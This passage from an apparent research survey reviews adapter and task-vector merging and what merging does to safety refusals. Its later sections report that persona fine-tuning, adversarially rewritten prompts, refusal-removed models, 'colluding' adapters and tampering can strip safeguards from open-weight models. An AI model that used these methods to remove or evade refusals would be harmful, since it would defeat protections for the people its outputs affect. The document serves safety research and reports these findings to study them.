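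They then added five vectors at once, one for each scale, in all 32 combinations of high and low. Instruction-following declined once the five strengths added up to more than 2, so they kept each strength between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the average correlation between a trait's intended strength and its measured score, and includes results from repeating the experiment on a Qwen model.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
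|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| Describing the personality in the prompt | 0.834 | 0.883 |

A correlation of 0.575 means that the chosen strengths account for about a third of the variation in the scores (0.575² = 0.33), compared with more than four-fifths for single traits. DARE recovered some of the loss, while TIES did not help the Llama model and made the Qwen model worse. Describing the personality in the prompt worked better than any merge, except on writing style in the Llama model, where task arithmetic with DARE did slightly better (0.304 against 0.289).

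Part of the fall from 0.9 may be a statistical effect. The single-trait test covered strengths up to 2.0 and the combined test only up to 0.4, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation even when control is equally good. However, the combined test was too easy in that all five vectors in a model had the same strength, so it does not show whether a developer could set each trait to its own intended strength, for example by making a model very extraverted and only slightly neurotic.

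The vectors probably interfere because they overlap. Their cosine similarities were above 0.3, even between vectors for opposite traits. All ten came from training on dialogues, so each probably contains a general conversational component as well as its own trait. Adding five vectors adds that component five times. If five vectors of length 1 all had a similarity of 0.3 to one another, their sum would have a length of 3.3, compared with 2.2 if they were orthogonal. This could also explain why instruction-following suffered.

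The results of subtraction fit this explanation. Subtracting a high-trait vector from the original model lowered the score for that trait, as intended. Subtracting a low-trait vector should have raised the score. The paper's text reports that it did, but in the paper's figures all five scores fell below the original model's, with agreeableness dropping from 4.24 to 3.60. The edited models also began answering personal questions with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. Both kinds of subtraction apparently removed some of the shared conversational component, which the model needs to express any personality.

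Better vectors might therefore help more than better merging rules. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took the difference between models trained on contrasting styles, which should cancel whatever the models have in common. They report that the resulting vectors can control several dimensions of style at once. But style is narrower than personality, so this is only indirect evidence that contrasting vectors would fix the Big Five merges.

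A trait can also be added to a persona from a separate round of training. *Personality Vector* combined 0.6 times the weight change for a Beethoven character with 1.4 times the high-extraversion vector, and the character's extraversion rose from 2.4 to 3.9. The questionnaire measured the added trait, so it doesn't show how much of the Beethoven character remained at 0.6.

### Auditing adapters before a merge

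Developers often merge adapters that strangers have published, and many of these do not fit the developer's model. *Audit Before You Merge* proposes checking that the base model named in the adapter's configuration file exactly matches the intended one, and that the norm of the adapter's total weight change exceeds 1, which excludes adapters that have almost no effect.

The researchers, Lenny Aharon, Neta Glazer and Lior Aharon, applied both checks to a random sample of 80 adapters that turned up in searches for two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The pass rate of 7.5 per cent corresponds to six adapters, all for the Llama model. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model from the one searched for, so most of the adapters that failed were mismatched rather than broken. An adapter made for version 0.2 of Mistral may work well on that version, but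 someone who picks it from the search results for version 0.3 will merge it into the wrong model.

They then merged four adapters that had passed. These had been trained for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. GSM8K is a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
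| All four added at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| All four scaled by 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% |

Adding the adapters at full strength lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points and the HumanEval score by 18.3. Scaling the adapters by 0.5 brought GSM8K back to within the margin of error of the unmerged model's score. HumanEval remained 6.7 points lower, but it has so few problems that the standard error on each score is nearly 4 points.

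The GSM8K loss may be the sum of the adapters' separate effects rather than a result of interference between them. Tested on their own, the code, mathematics and general-language adapters lowered the score by 2.2, 4.7 and 5.3 points, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. Together these make a loss of 10.6 points, almost equal to the loss from the full-strength merge. Scaling by 0.5 is also less successful than it appears, because the table measures how well the base model's abilities survived, not whether the adapters still worked, and a model with none of the four adapters would have passed the same test. The adapters had little to contribute anyway, since the clearest gain any of them made on its own subject was one point, for the mathematics adapter on a harder set of mathematics problems.

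Including one unsuitable adapter lowered performance more than the choice of merging method did. When the researchers added an adapter trained on Llama-3 to the four trained on Llama-3.1, the GSM8K score fell from 61.5 to 38.1 per cent in a rerun of the full-strength merge. A quick comparison of outputs on ten short prompts did not reveal the problem, since the adapter shifted the model's next-word probabilities no more than suitable ones did. The researchers attribute the drop to the mismatched base, but this adapter's weight change was also nearly three times as large as the largest of the other four. The experiment did not test the adapter on its proper base, so it can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of size.

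### Limits on reusing adapters

Liu and colleagues tested merging on a much larger scale, with 958 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 62 tasks. The unmodified model averaged 46.7 per cent. Training one new adapter on 100 examples of the task raised this to 65.7 per cent, and merging that adapter with 30 public ones, with weights tuned on the same examples, raised it to 67.5 per cent. When they replaced the contents of the public adapters with random numbers, the score was still 67.2 per cent, so hardly any of the extra gain came from what the public adapters had learned. Merging did transfer something useful when they used adapters they had trained themselves on closely related tasks.

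TIES scored 46.7 per cent in these tests, the same as the unmodified model, although it was the best method for GSM8K in *Audit Before You Merge*. Both results make sense if TIES tends to leave a model close to its base, because the model would then do well on tests of abilities it already had but poorly on tests of newly added ones.

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* that combined adapters rely more on surface patterns than on logically integrating what each has learned. An earlier version of the work, *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs* (2025), proves a theorem about a simplified one-layer model. Suppose that in such a model one adapter stores the fact that Ann is married to Ben, and another that Ben lives in Oslo. Each adapter responds to the internal pattern that its own question produces and pushes the model towards its own answer. The question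 "Where does Ann's spouse live?" partly matches both patterns, so together the adapters push the model towards a mixture of "Ben" and "Oslo", without first identifying Ben and then finding where he lives.

Experiments on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters agreed with the theorem. Chen and colleagues combined the two adapters with a routing method, which reweights the adapters for each token instead of merging them once, and the models answered only 1 to 9 per cent of such questions correctly. When the training data for both adapters also included worked examples of two-step reasoning about other people, the models answered 74 to 95 per cent correctly. The same examples without the written-out reasoning hardly helped.

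Cheerfulness and formality do not have to be chained in this way, and the developer may want a mixture of the two. The theorem matters more for traits that depend on each other. If one adapter helps a model notice that a user is anxious and another makes it soften criticism for anxious users, a model with both adapters added together may not soften its criticism in response to the anxiety it notices.

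Merging also weakens traits in a way that training on both datasets at once can avoid. Zangooei and colleagues show that a single merging coefficient scales the changes to the weights by the same fraction in every direction, even directions that don't affect how well the model fits one adapter's data. Suppose formality requires raising a certain weight by 1, and the cheerfulness adapter doesn't change that weight because cheerfulness does not depend on it. An equal merge raises the weight by 0.5, whereas joint training can raise it by the full 1.

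In experiments that trained small models to judge other models' answers, joint training scored 90.4 on average, compared with 86.6 for the best merge and 87.9 for the main adapter alone. The researchers had designed their data to favour joint training, and they note that earlier work with two unrelated datasets found merging better. Joint training is worth trying if a developer still has the training data for both traits.

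### Why nearly orthogonal changes can still interfere

Two adapters can interfere with each other even when their weight changes are orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of zero. For rank-1 adapters, the similarity of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the similarity of the two Bs times the similarity of the two As, so it is zero if either pair is orthogonal. Suppose A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1), which read different parts of the input, and B₁ = (1, 0) and B₂ = (−1, 0), which push the output in opposite directions. The weight changes are orthogonal because the As are. But on the input (1, 1), the first adapter adds (1, 0) to the output and the second adds (−1, 0), so their effects cancel.

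Two dispositions will often overlap in this way, because both are active on nearly every input. Adapters also aren't trained to reduce their output when another trait is active. *MORE* (2026) measured the effect in an image generator with a separate adapter for each subject, such as a particular cat or toy. With 10 adapters in the pool, the combined output of the others typically had 8 times the energy of a subject's own adapter on the words describing that subject. With 20 adapters, it typically had 17 times the energy.

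Adapters can also interfere with each other across layers. An adapter usually changes many layers, so the first adapter's effect in an early layer alters the second adapter's inputs in a later one, and the second was not trained on such inputs. Comparing the two sets of weights can't reveal this interference, because it depends on the whole computation.

Low similarity is also unremarkable, because two random lists of a million numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001 in size. Two large, unrelated weight changes should therefore be nearly orthogonal, and the personality vectors' similarity of 0.3 is the result that needs explaining. High overlap is a useful warning of problems, but its absence is weak evidence that there are none. The robot experiments described earlier found the same for subtraction.

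Forcing adapters to be orthogonal has done little to improve merging. *Audit Before You Merge* removed from each new adapter any part whose output overlapped with that of the adapters already merged. This raised the GSM8K score by 2 points and left the HumanEval score unchanged. *LILAC* (2026) reports that, in an image generator, adapters trained to be orthogonal merged no better than ordinary ones at any rank tested.

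*LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports that destructive interference was not a dominant effect. Its method chooses and weights adapters separately for each input, so irrelevant ones receive a weight near zero. This works when most adapters are irrelevant to most inputs. But an adapter for cheerfulness is relevant to almost any input, so such a method is unlikely to give it a weight near zero.

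## Whether merging safety and persona adapters preserves safety

A persona adapter and a safety adapter both affect the reply when a user asks for something harmful. The developer wants the safety adapter to determine whether the model helps and the persona adapter to affect only how it talks, but merging adds their weight changes together without keeping these roles separate.

"Preserving safety" can mean keeping any of three abilities: refusing harmful requests, recognising how harmful a request is, and still answering harmless requests. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets three questions about sleeping pills. One customer asks for the usual dose, another asks whether it is dangerous to drink alcohol after taking one, and a third asks how to slip some into a flatmate's tea. A model that refuses all three would pass a test made up only of harmful requests, but it would fail the customer who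 needs to know about alcohol for their own safety. A model that recognises degrees of harm could state the dose, warn about alcohol and refuse to help with the tea.

### Refusal can survive while harm grading disappears

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested all three abilities on Gemma-3-1B-IT, a Google chat model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 examples from a benchmark called CARES. Some of these prompts are direct, and others disguise the request or present it as role-play. They fine-tuned another copy to refuse harmful prompts, using about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's refusals.

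They then merged the two copies in equal proportions using four methods: plain averaging, TIES, DARE followed by TIES, and SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
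| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merged models kept most of the refusal training, but none graded more than 12.9 per cent of prompts correctly. They also refused 19 to 27 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 7 per cent for the original Gemma. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) had already reported that existing merging methods did not resolve this conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

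Picking one of four equally common grades at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. The merged models scored far below that, which suggests that they often gave no valid grade, perhaps because they refused instead. They still refused most adversarial prompts and answered most harmless ones, so they could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones to some extent. They lost the ability to report finer degrees of harm, but the test can't show whether some of that knowledge remained inside them. The grading specialist's refusal rate of 0.8 per cent is probably also misleading. That model had learned to reply to prompts with a grade, so not refusing does not mean that it gave harmful help.

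### How far the size of the weight changes explains the loss

The two weight changes were nearly orthogonal rather than opposed, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal change was four to five times as large as the grading change. Its norm was 0.84 to 1.41 in each layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading change. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the larger change overwhelmed the smaller one.

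This explanation fits TIES best, because TIES favours larger changes. Where the two changes had different signs, TIES kept the refusal change 73.5 per cent of the time. The explanation fits plain averaging less well, because averaging halves both changes whatever their size. Half of the grading change may be too weak to make Gemma grade prompts, even with no other change present. The experiment did not include a model with only that half-strength change, which would have tested this. SLERP adds little independent evidence, because the merging software falls back on plain averaging when two sets of weights are almost parallel, as these were.

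Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples, to match the grading specialist, and repeated the merges.

| Model in the rerun | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal specialist | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Plain averaging | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
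| DARE with TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

DARE with TIES now produced the best grader of any merge, but its other two scores were almost the same as the original Gemma's, so it had lost almost all of its refusal training. Merges made with the other three methods still lost the ability to grade, so the difference in training data cannot fully explain the original result.

The rerun matched the number of training examples, not the size of the weight changes, but it did make the refusal change smaller. The share of weights that moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10 to 0.002 per cent. Choudhary and colleagues say the results support their explanation, but acknowledge that the retrained specialist was also worse at refusing, so the effect of a smaller weight change is hard to separate from the effect of weaker refusal. Rescaling the two original weight changes to the same norm before merging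 would be a cleaner test, which they leave for future work.

They also searched for the attention heads (components that select which earlier words to use) that each model needed. The merged models could hardly grade, even though each still used 49 to 65 per cent of the heads that the grading specialist had needed, so a head can remain active without serving its original function.

These results come from one small model and one pair of behaviours. Both specialists were trained with full fine-tuning, so adapters might behave differently. Every merge gave the two changes equal weight, and giving the grading change a larger weight might preserve more of it. The experiment shows that merging can fail to preserve a safety behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

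### Why safe plus safe is not always safe

Before the merge, both Gemma specialists had learned something useful for safety, and each did its own job well. Because refusing is a yes-or-no decision, testing adapters separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. For example, a model might refuse whenever an internal score rises above 1, and a harmless question about medicines might raise that score to 0.6. If two adapters each added 0.3, the model would answer with either one alone, at 0.9, but refuse with both, at 1.2.

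Combining adapters can also weaken a model's refusals, even when each adapter seems harmless on its own, as Ding reported in *Colluding LoRA* (2026).

Hammoud and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model less safe. Their remedy uses synthetic safety data and a new optimisation for each merge.

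In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined how much the damage to safety depends on what is merged. They made 120 merged models by combining each of three chat models with each of two additions, using four merging methods at five strengths. One addition was a harmless mathematics adapter, and the other was a public model with its refusals removed. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted a failure only when two automatic judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

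| Chat model | Harmful answers before merging | With the mathematics adapter | With the model that does not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

For Qwen and Llama, the mathematics adapter did no harm on this test. Both models appeared to improve, but mostly because of how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so this isn't evidence that mathematics training makes a model safer. For Mistral, which began with weak refusals, the mathematics adapter did nearly as much damage as the model that had lost its refusals. The merging method made little difference, as results for the four methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points.

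An adapter's safety therefore depends partly on the model it is added to. A Mistral user could learn very little from a label showing that an adapter passed a safety test on Llama.

### SafeMERGE and its layer-by-layer test

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals even without a merge, and several groups have used merging to repair the damage. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) combine a task adapter with a safety adapter, but only in the layers where the task adapter seems to have departed from the model's safety training. They train the safety adapter on a small public set of harmful prompts paired with safe answers, trying between 100 and 2,500 examples and keeping the adapter that produces the fewest harmful answers.

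The method then works through the adapted layers:

1. Subtract the original pre-trained weights from the chat model's weights. The difference, V, represents what instruction and safety training changed in that layer.
2. Multiply the task adapter's weight change, ΔW, by C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. This emphasises the part of ΔW that acts along the output directions V changed most.
3. Compute ρ, the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. A high value means that the adapter acts mostly along those directions.
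4. If ρ is below a chosen threshold, replace the layer's change with λΔW(task) + (1 − λ)ΔW(safety). Otherwise, leave the task adapter's change as it is.

With λ = 0.7, for example, a flagged layer gets 70 per cent of the task adapter's change and 30 per cent of the safety adapter's. The best thresholds were usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

The following results are for adapters trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The harm figures are the share of answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, that an automatic judge flagged as unsafe.

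| Model | Harm: original | Harm: task adapter | Harm: SafeMERGE | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: task adapter | GSM8K: SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 22.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 73.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 58.4% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 54.6% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

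The merge removed most or all of the harm that task training had added, and three of the four models ended up safer on this test than the original chat model. They also kept their new mathematical ability. Choosing layers by how far their weights had moved, instead of by ρ, worked much worse on Llama-3.1. It left 17.4 per cent of answers harmful and cut the mathematics score to 42.1 per cent.

The test can detect a change that acts outside the directions V emphasises, but it can't show whether a change within those directions helps or harms. Reversing the sign of ΔW leaves ρ unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so an adapter that reinforces exactly what safety training did to a layer gets the same score as one that reverses it.

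The distinction matters because Ma and colleagues found that weight changes that remove refusals can lie within a model's safety directions. They estimated these directions by comparing a chat model with a version modified to remove its refusals, whereas Djuhera and colleagues defined V differently. About 99 per cent of the refusal-removing change lay within the directions, partly because Ma and colleagues had used the same kind of change to define them. For mathematics and code adapters, the figure was about 0.1 per cent.

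Low overlap did not guarantee safety either. Another model, which had lost its refusals through a different kind of training, also had an overlap of about 0.1 per cent, yet merging it into Qwen raised the share of harmful answers from 20 to 47 per cent.

SafeMERGE's good results therefore support the complete procedure, including its safety adapter, more than they support ρ as a measure of danger. The main results also omit two of the three safety abilities, grading harm and avoiding refusals of harmless requests. The merged Llama-3.1 model scored 78.3 per cent on a test of following ordinary instructions, the same as the original, which is at least mild evidence that it had not started refusing everything.

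### Adding the alignment of a whole chat model

MergeAlign, a method from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, starts from the model that existed before any chat training. It adds two weight changes to this model's weights, θ:

θ + τ(domain) + τ(alignment)

The domain vector comes from a model specialized in medicine or finance, and the alignment vector comes from the general chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both vectors are used at full strength. The safety figures below are the share of safe answers on prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

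| Model | Medical tests | Safe answers (medicine) | Financial tests | Safe answers (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7% | 74.5 | 53.0% |
| Chat model | 58.1 | 98.8% | 70.8 | 98.8% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 74.1 | 97.9% |

The merged models were nearly as safe as the chat model and nearly as knowledgeable as the specialists. The averages hide some losses, such as a fall from 74.4 to 67.6 on ConvFinQA, one of the five financial tests. The safety score counts any safe answer, so it would not fall if a model also refused harmless questions.

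MergeAlign made a coding model safer with little loss of skill, but it made a mathematics model both worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. MergeAlign is also quite different from merging two adapters, because its alignment vector contains all the changes that turned the pre-trained model into a chat model, whereas a safety adapter may have learned from a few thousand examples or fewer.

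*LED-Merging* (2025) presents a method that chooses which neurons to take from each model. It reports that merging a safety-aligned Llama-3 model with a coding model reduced the rate of successful attacks to 14.75 per cent, compared with 61.25 per cent for the coding model and 21.5 per cent for the safety-aligned one. But when the same method merged the safety-aligned model with a mathematics specialist, the GSM8K score fell to 52.4 per cent, from 79.0 for the specialist alone. Task arithmetic did far worse, at 13.1. Song and Zheng call the trade-off between ability and safety difficult to navigate in practice.

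### Merging a tuned model with its earlier self

The simplest repair needs no safety adapter. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, trained a chat model on a task with LoRA, then averaged the tuned weights with the original ones:

(1 − λ)θ(original) + λθ(tuned) = θ(original) + λτ

This is equivalent to applying the adapter at lower strength, as the right-hand side shows. It works if lowering the strength reduces the adapter's damage to refusals more than it reduces the adapter's useful effect.

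Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between doctors and patients caused the most damage. The table compares three ways of merging the tuned model with the original on two sets of harmful requests. The task score measures how closely the model's medical answers resemble the reference answers.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Task score | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
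|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.524 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| After medical training | 0.571 | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Plain averaging | 0.574 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| DARE | 0.576 | 5.6% | 23.4% |
| SLERP | 0.579 | 5.8% | 24.3% |

In Farn and colleagues' tests, plain averaging removed nearly all the added harm without lowering the task score, while DARE and SLERP left many more harmful answers on HEx-PHI. Ma and colleagues found that the merging method hardly mattered, but they compared the methods at the same strengths. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method according to its performance on the task, so DARE and SLERP may have done worse simply because they added the adapter at a higher strength.

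Merging helped less in other cases. After training on reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 17.9 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests. Plain averaging reduced this to 12.3 per cent, still above the original model's 9.1 per cent. Merging gave no improvement for some categories of harmful request.

### Why success on fixed prompts is not enough

Most of these safety results come from testing models on a fixed list of harmful requests. Ma and colleagues also tested their models against attackers who adapt their prompts to get past refusals. On a sample of 50 requests, one merge of Qwen with the mathematics adapter gave harmful answers to 10 per cent of the plain requests and 28 per cent of the adapted ones. For the corresponding Llama merge, the rates were 6 and 12 per cent.

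The difference was larger with another set of rewritten prompts. Merges of Qwen and the mathematics adapter that had looked safe now failed on 66 to 76 per cent of requests, whereas the Llama merges failed on 22 to 24 per cent. A merge based on Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to only 2 per cent of plain requests, the best score of six models, but failed on 60 per cent of the rewritten ones.

Gemma had already failed on 64 per cent of the rewritten requests before merging, so merging did not create this weakness, but the fixed list had not revealed it. A repair that returns a model to its original score on a fixed list may have restored only refusals that were already easy to get around.

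### What persona training does to refusals

When someone asks for help with a crime, a persona adapter still affects the model's response, while a mathematics adapter has little effect. If the persona is a villain, agreeing to help may fit the character.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured this effect by fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct separately on 95 characters. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 98.5 to 74.8 per cent on average, but it varied widely by character. The model trained on Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5 per cent, and the one trained on Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 per cent. The figure was 88.9 per cent for Stephen Hawking and 94.0 per cent for Queen Catherine.

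The base model mattered too. For a selection of ten characters, with full fine-tuning, the average refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests changed as follows:

| Base model | Before role-play training | After ordinary training | After safety-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

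The last column shows Zhao and colleagues' remedy, SaRFT. For each training example, they give the original model two prompts, one telling it to play the character and the other also telling it to ignore moral and legal limits. If the example is more probable under the second prompt, SaRFT treats it as risky. Training then uses a KL divergence penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour on the risky examples. The models learned their roles about as well as with ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues report that safety fell by only about 1 per cent when they used SaRFT with LoRA adapters.

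Villains had a higher share of risky examples than benign characters, about 41 per cent for Gaston and 20 per cent for Hawking. This suggests that much of the danger comes from what a persona adapter learns about the character, so a developer can reduce it during training instead of relying on a later merge.

Some of the measured fall in refusals may come from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each answer explicitly rejected the request, but a character can decline without saying no. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Llama-3.1-8B. Asked where to buy steroids, the original model said it couldn't help. A sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and suggested legal supplements. A poetic version talked about rivers carving stone through patience. Maiya and colleagues count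 all of these as refusals, but a judge looking for an explicit rejection might not. Missed refusals could explain a few points of the drop for a gentle character, but hardly the drop of more than 70 points for Freddy Krueger.

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas on three small open models using rank-64 LoRA adapters. Each persona came from about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to bring humour to serious topics. For each persona, they trained one adapter to prefer a larger model's in-character answers, then a second on 12,000 transcripts in which the model reflected on its character or talked to itself, and merged the two for release. Merging was easier here because both adapters taught the same persona and the second was trained to work with the first. Two separately trained adapters for different traits would have neither advantage.

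The resulting personas were hard to remove. In one test, the original model gave the opening answer in a neutral voice and the trained model continued from there. A classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 at recognising the intended persona in the Llama continuations after both stages of training, compared with 0.79 after only the first. Instructions to stop role-playing also worked less well on these models than on models given their persona through a prompt.

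The models mostly kept their general ability, except with a deliberately malicious persona, which lowered Llama's score on a broad knowledge test from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent. But the main experiments measured character, coherence and knowledge, and included no benchmark of harmful requests. The steroid answers show that a persona can change the style of a refusal without removing it, but not how often this happens.

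### Merging a persona adapter with a safety adapter

No published experiment appears to have merged a persona adapter with a separately trained safety adapter and then tested the result for safety. The closest merges of character traits are in *Personality Vector*, whose main experiments measured personality and instruction following, not refusals.

SafeMERGE gives some reason for optimism, because a safety adapter repaired the damage from mathematics and medical training. Personas are a harder case. The mathematics adapter mostly helps with different requests from those where it weakens refusals, so a merge can reduce the damage without making the model worse at mathematics. But a villain's willingness to help with a crime may be part of the persona the developer wanted. Restoring the refusals could then weaken the character, and the merged model might keep a sinister voice while refusing,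 or partly lose both the voice and the refusals.

A larger persona weight change could also weaken the safety adapter's effect after merging. In the Gemma experiment, the behaviour with far more training data produced the larger weight change and survived the merge. Maiya and colleagues used 12,000 transcripts for just one stage of each persona, whereas SafeMERGE's safety adapters were trained on at most 2,500 examples. If the persona's weight change were several times larger, TIES would tend to favour the persona wherever the two conflicted. This is only a prediction, because the number of examples does not by itself determine the size of a weight change. A developer can compare the norms of the two weight changes before merging to check it.

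Merging a safety adapter with a gentle persona adapter could plausibly preserve most refusals in a chat model with robust refusals. There is no good evidence to expect this with a villain persona or a model that refuses unreliably before the merge. None of the persona or repair studies measured harm grading, so nothing published so far supports assuming that a persona merge would preserve it.

An experiment with existing tools could settle much of this by comparing the base model, each adapter alone at full and at merged strength, and the merged model. Testing the adapters alone at merged strength is essential because it would show whether an ability was lost to interference from the other adapter or to its own adapter's reduced strength. The experiment would test each model on plain and adapted harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a harm-grading task, and would check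 whether the persona remained. Including both a villain and a kind character would show whether the safety adapter can separate a character's voice from its willingness to do harm.

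## What removable dispositions mean for open-weight models

A developer who merges a persona adapter with a safety adapter can test the result before deciding whether to release it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and change its weights, the developer makes that decision only once. After release, any user can subtract or merge adapters, or retrain the model. These operations work the same way on good and bad traits, so a user can delete a model's habit of refusing to help with crimes as easily as its habit of flattering people.

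Removing refusals is easier than removing flattery because the result doesn't have to be as good. Someone removing flattery usually wants a removal that passes all four tests described earlier, but someone removing refusals can tolerate some damage and ask again when a request fails, as long as the model helps often enough to be useful. Quick relearning after a reversal could help restore lost refusals, but only for someone who wants them back.

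### The argument that safety tuning binds only the willing

The case for thinking that safety tuning gives open-weight models little protection has four steps:

1. The weights are public, so the developer cannot control who uses or changes them.
2. The disposition to refuse harmful requests is a modest weight change, added to a model that already had the abilities in question.
3. People can undo such a change cheaply and keep the abilities.
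4. The disposition therefore restrains only those who are willing to keep it.

### Public weights cannot be recalled

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI controlled access to the model, so it could go back to an earlier version. It cannot withdraw existing copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Anyone running that model can also switch off filters that check its inputs and outputs.

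The largest open models are easier to download than to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Even at four bits each, those weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to use such a model through a hosting company, which can monitor its users. But one group with enough hardware can modify the model and offer it to everyone else, so the first step of the argument holds even for models of this size.

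### Safety training leaves the knowledge in place

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

The small weight changes that Song and Zheng describe are weak evidence for this, because even rank-1 adapters have caused broad misalignment. Comparing what a model knows before and after safety training is more informative. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports this comparison for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 56.2 per cent as a pre-trained model and 56.4 per cent after it was trained to follow instructions safely. Qwen2.5-7B went from 60.8 to 58.4 per cent. Alignment left nearly all of the hazardous knowledge in place in these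 two models.

This supports the second step as a description of common practice. It doesn't show that safety must take this form, and the argument wouldn't apply to a developer who kept the knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Removing safety tuning is cheap

It is well established that people can remove safety tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have further trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

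Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how widespread the weakness is by applying nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help. They counted only versions that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the harm score above 0.74. Five of the models had received extra training meant to prevent this. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

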